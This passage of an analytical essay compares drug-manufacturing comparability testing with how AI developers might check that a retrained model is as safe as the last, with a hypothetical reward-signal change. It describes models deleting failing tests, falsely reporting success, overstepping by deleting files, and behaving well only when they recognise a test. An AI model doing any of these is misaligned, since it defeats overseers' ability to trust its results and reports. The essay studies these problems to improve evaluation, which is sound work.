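Drug companies do something similar when they make pilot batches in a tank of perhaps 200 litres before using one of 2,000. A pilot batch is cheap enough to lose, and it may reveal that the cells grow poorly in a new medium. Regulators expect a company that relies on small tanks to show that their results predict those of the large one, usually by running the same process at both scales and comparing the antibodies. OpenAI could try this with an earlier generation of models by checking which faults in a large model had already appeared in the smaller runs that preceded it. It has not published such a comparison.

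Scaling up also has a different purpose. A drug company wants the same antibody from the larger tank and treats any difference as a possible problem. OpenAI wants a more capable model from the larger run, and that model may find ways to cheat that the smaller models missed. Bad results from small runs are therefore more informative than good ones. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of large runs produce a seriously misaligned model, and that small runs reveal half of those cases in advance and never raise a false alarm. A clean set of small runs would lower the chance of a seriously misaligned large model from 20% to about 11%.

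### Stage reviews and safety cases

OpenAI also reviews each model's safety before it moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and again before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time. The company also isolates models during training and monitors what they do, which limits the harm if its other evidence is wrong.

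The stages resemble the phases of a clinical trial, in which a few people receive a drug before many do. They give OpenAI more evidence about one model but don't show how much of it applies to the next. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to answering that question. OpenAI's risk assessments may draw on what it has learned from other deployed models. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If a change to the reward signal were one of those conditions, the next team to make that change would know which conclusions to reexamine.

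In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, these would be full safety cases of the kind that Feakins and colleagues describe in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and cautions that new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. The emergence of new behaviour also limits what small runs can show about large ones.

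Some of the proposals would make later comparisons easier. Developers would review their training data and adjust their graders to penalize cheating, according to The Indian Express. They would also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring other models, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese news site IT之家. A drug company that finds a virus in a cell bank similarly has to identify every batch made from that bank. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. They would all work for the developer, much as a quality unit works for its drug company, but no outside inspector would have to check their decisions.

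In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work will complement its safety cases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the announcements. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months. They will first examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, using checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. The blogger welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even with full access, a team that needs four months can't repeat its work for every update, so OpenAI will have to judge how much of the result applies to later models.

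### A developer changes the reward signal

A hypothetical example shows how far a developer could get with comparability today. The public has used a coding assistant, Model A, for six months, and users complain that it stops before finishing long jobs. During training, a grader scored each job on whether the code was correct and whether the model's report on its work was honest. To train Model B, the developer starts from the same base model and adds a bonus for finishing the job, but changes nothing else.

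An AI developer can describe a change to its grader precisely, because it can list every line that differs, but working out what the change could affect is harder. A drug company can often predict this from chemistry, while the AI developer has to reason from a handful of past cases, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy and the reward-hacking experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Those cases give the developer good reason to look for cheating, false claims of success and actions beyond what the user allowed, but the developer can't know whether that list is complete.

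When a company changes a production step, FDA asks for tests at that step. The equivalent here is to run the old and new graders on pairs of answers that Model A has already given. If the graders rank 2,000 of 50,000 pairs differently, staff can read a few hundred of those pairs. They might find that the new grader often gives the higher score to a program in which the model has deleted a failing test. The developer would then have found the fault before training Model B. This check doesn't cover tricks that Model A never tried, so the developer also needs to record how often Model B cheats during training.

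**Testing the models side by side.** Suppose the developer gives both models 1,000 tests of each kind:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes a long job | 55% | 70% |
| Refuses a dangerous request | 98% | 98% |
| Falsely reports success | 2% | 3% |

The improvement on long jobs is far too large to be noise. The refusal rates are equal, but with 1,000 requests per model, Model B's true failure rate could still be about one percentage point higher than Model A's. Whether that is close enough depends on a limit that the developer should have set beforehand. The rise in false reports could be chance, since two equally honest models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. Automated tests are cheap to run, so the developer can run 10,000. If the rates stay at 2% and 3%, Model B is clearly less honest.

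The developer still wouldn't know that the bonus was responsible. If the rate of false reports varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, two models trained with the *same* grader would differ by a point or more about 16% of the time. Training four models with each grader would make the comparison much clearer. The developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to keep the bonus for the next model, but not to decide whether to release Model B, which is less honest either way.

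Wang and colleagues could judge the remaining differences in their new antibody by comparing it with 28 earlier batches, which showed how much the old process normally varied. The AI developer has only one Model A, so it has no normal range to compare against. It also knows little about what a difference means for users. A model that tries harder to finish a task may be what they want, or it may delete files that were in its way.

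**Adding further studies.** When laboratory results leave doubt, a drug company studies the product in people. Similarly, an AI developer can let its own staff use Model B and then release it to a small group, though a small release would still miss rare harms. It can also put Model B in the situations where Model A misbehaved. OpenAI did something like this after a model built for long tasks took misaligned actions in internal use. It replayed some of those situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI was testing its safeguards, but the same method would work for comparing two models.

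Under this process, some of the evidence about Model A would carry over to Model B. Both share a base model, so tests showing that Model A knew little about nerve agents probably hold for Model B. The developer can quickly rerun the refusal tests and would have to repeat part of the red-teaming. The six months of public experience with long jobs would be weak evidence about Model B, because the developer set out to change how the model behaves on such jobs.

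### Comparing attributes when the new model is meant to be different

For omalizumab, scientists could list the attributes that matter and rank them by risk, because they knew which part of the antibody binds its target. AI developers have no agreed list. Each chooses its own safety tests, so two companies could both report that a new model was comparable to the old one after measuring different things. A standard list would help, but it would take time to find out which measurements predict harm, and a list fixed too early might leave out something like sycophancy.

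Comparability also assumes that the manufacturer wants the product to stay the same. If a company deliberately made an antibody five times as potent, regulators would treat it as a new medicine. AI developers regularly aim for changes of this kind. They could use a weaker standard than comparability, under which the new model can be more capable but must do no worse on safety tests. But a more capable model can pose a higher risk even if its safety scores are the same. Suppose the old and new models each comply with 2% of requests for help with a cyberattack, but an attack that uses the new model's help does five times as much damage. The expected harm is then five times as great, and the developer would need better safeguards to keep the risk from rising.

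The most awkward problem is that models may recognize tests. Side-by-side comparison is normally robust to a flawed test. If a laboratory's potency test reads 10% low, it reads low for both batches, and the comparison is still fair. This no longer works if the flaw affects one product more than the other. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, which happens in a fraction *a* of cases, and otherwise misbehaves at its true rate *r*. The test then measures

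*m* = *r*(1 − *a*).

Suppose models behave well in tests they recognize and behave as they ordinarily would in the rest. An old model that recognizes 20% of tests and misbehaves 2.5% of the time in ordinary use would misbehave in 2% of tests. So would a new model that recognizes 60% of tests and misbehaves 5% of the time in ordinary use. The developer would see the same test result for both, although the new model misbehaves twice as often in ordinary use.

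If the developer could measure *a*, it could correct for this by dividing *m* by 1 − *a*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set levels at which they would block further progress. Developers now rely partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, so they will underestimate *a* if the model recognizes a test without mentioning it. A developer has particular reason to distrust its estimate if it accidentally rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.
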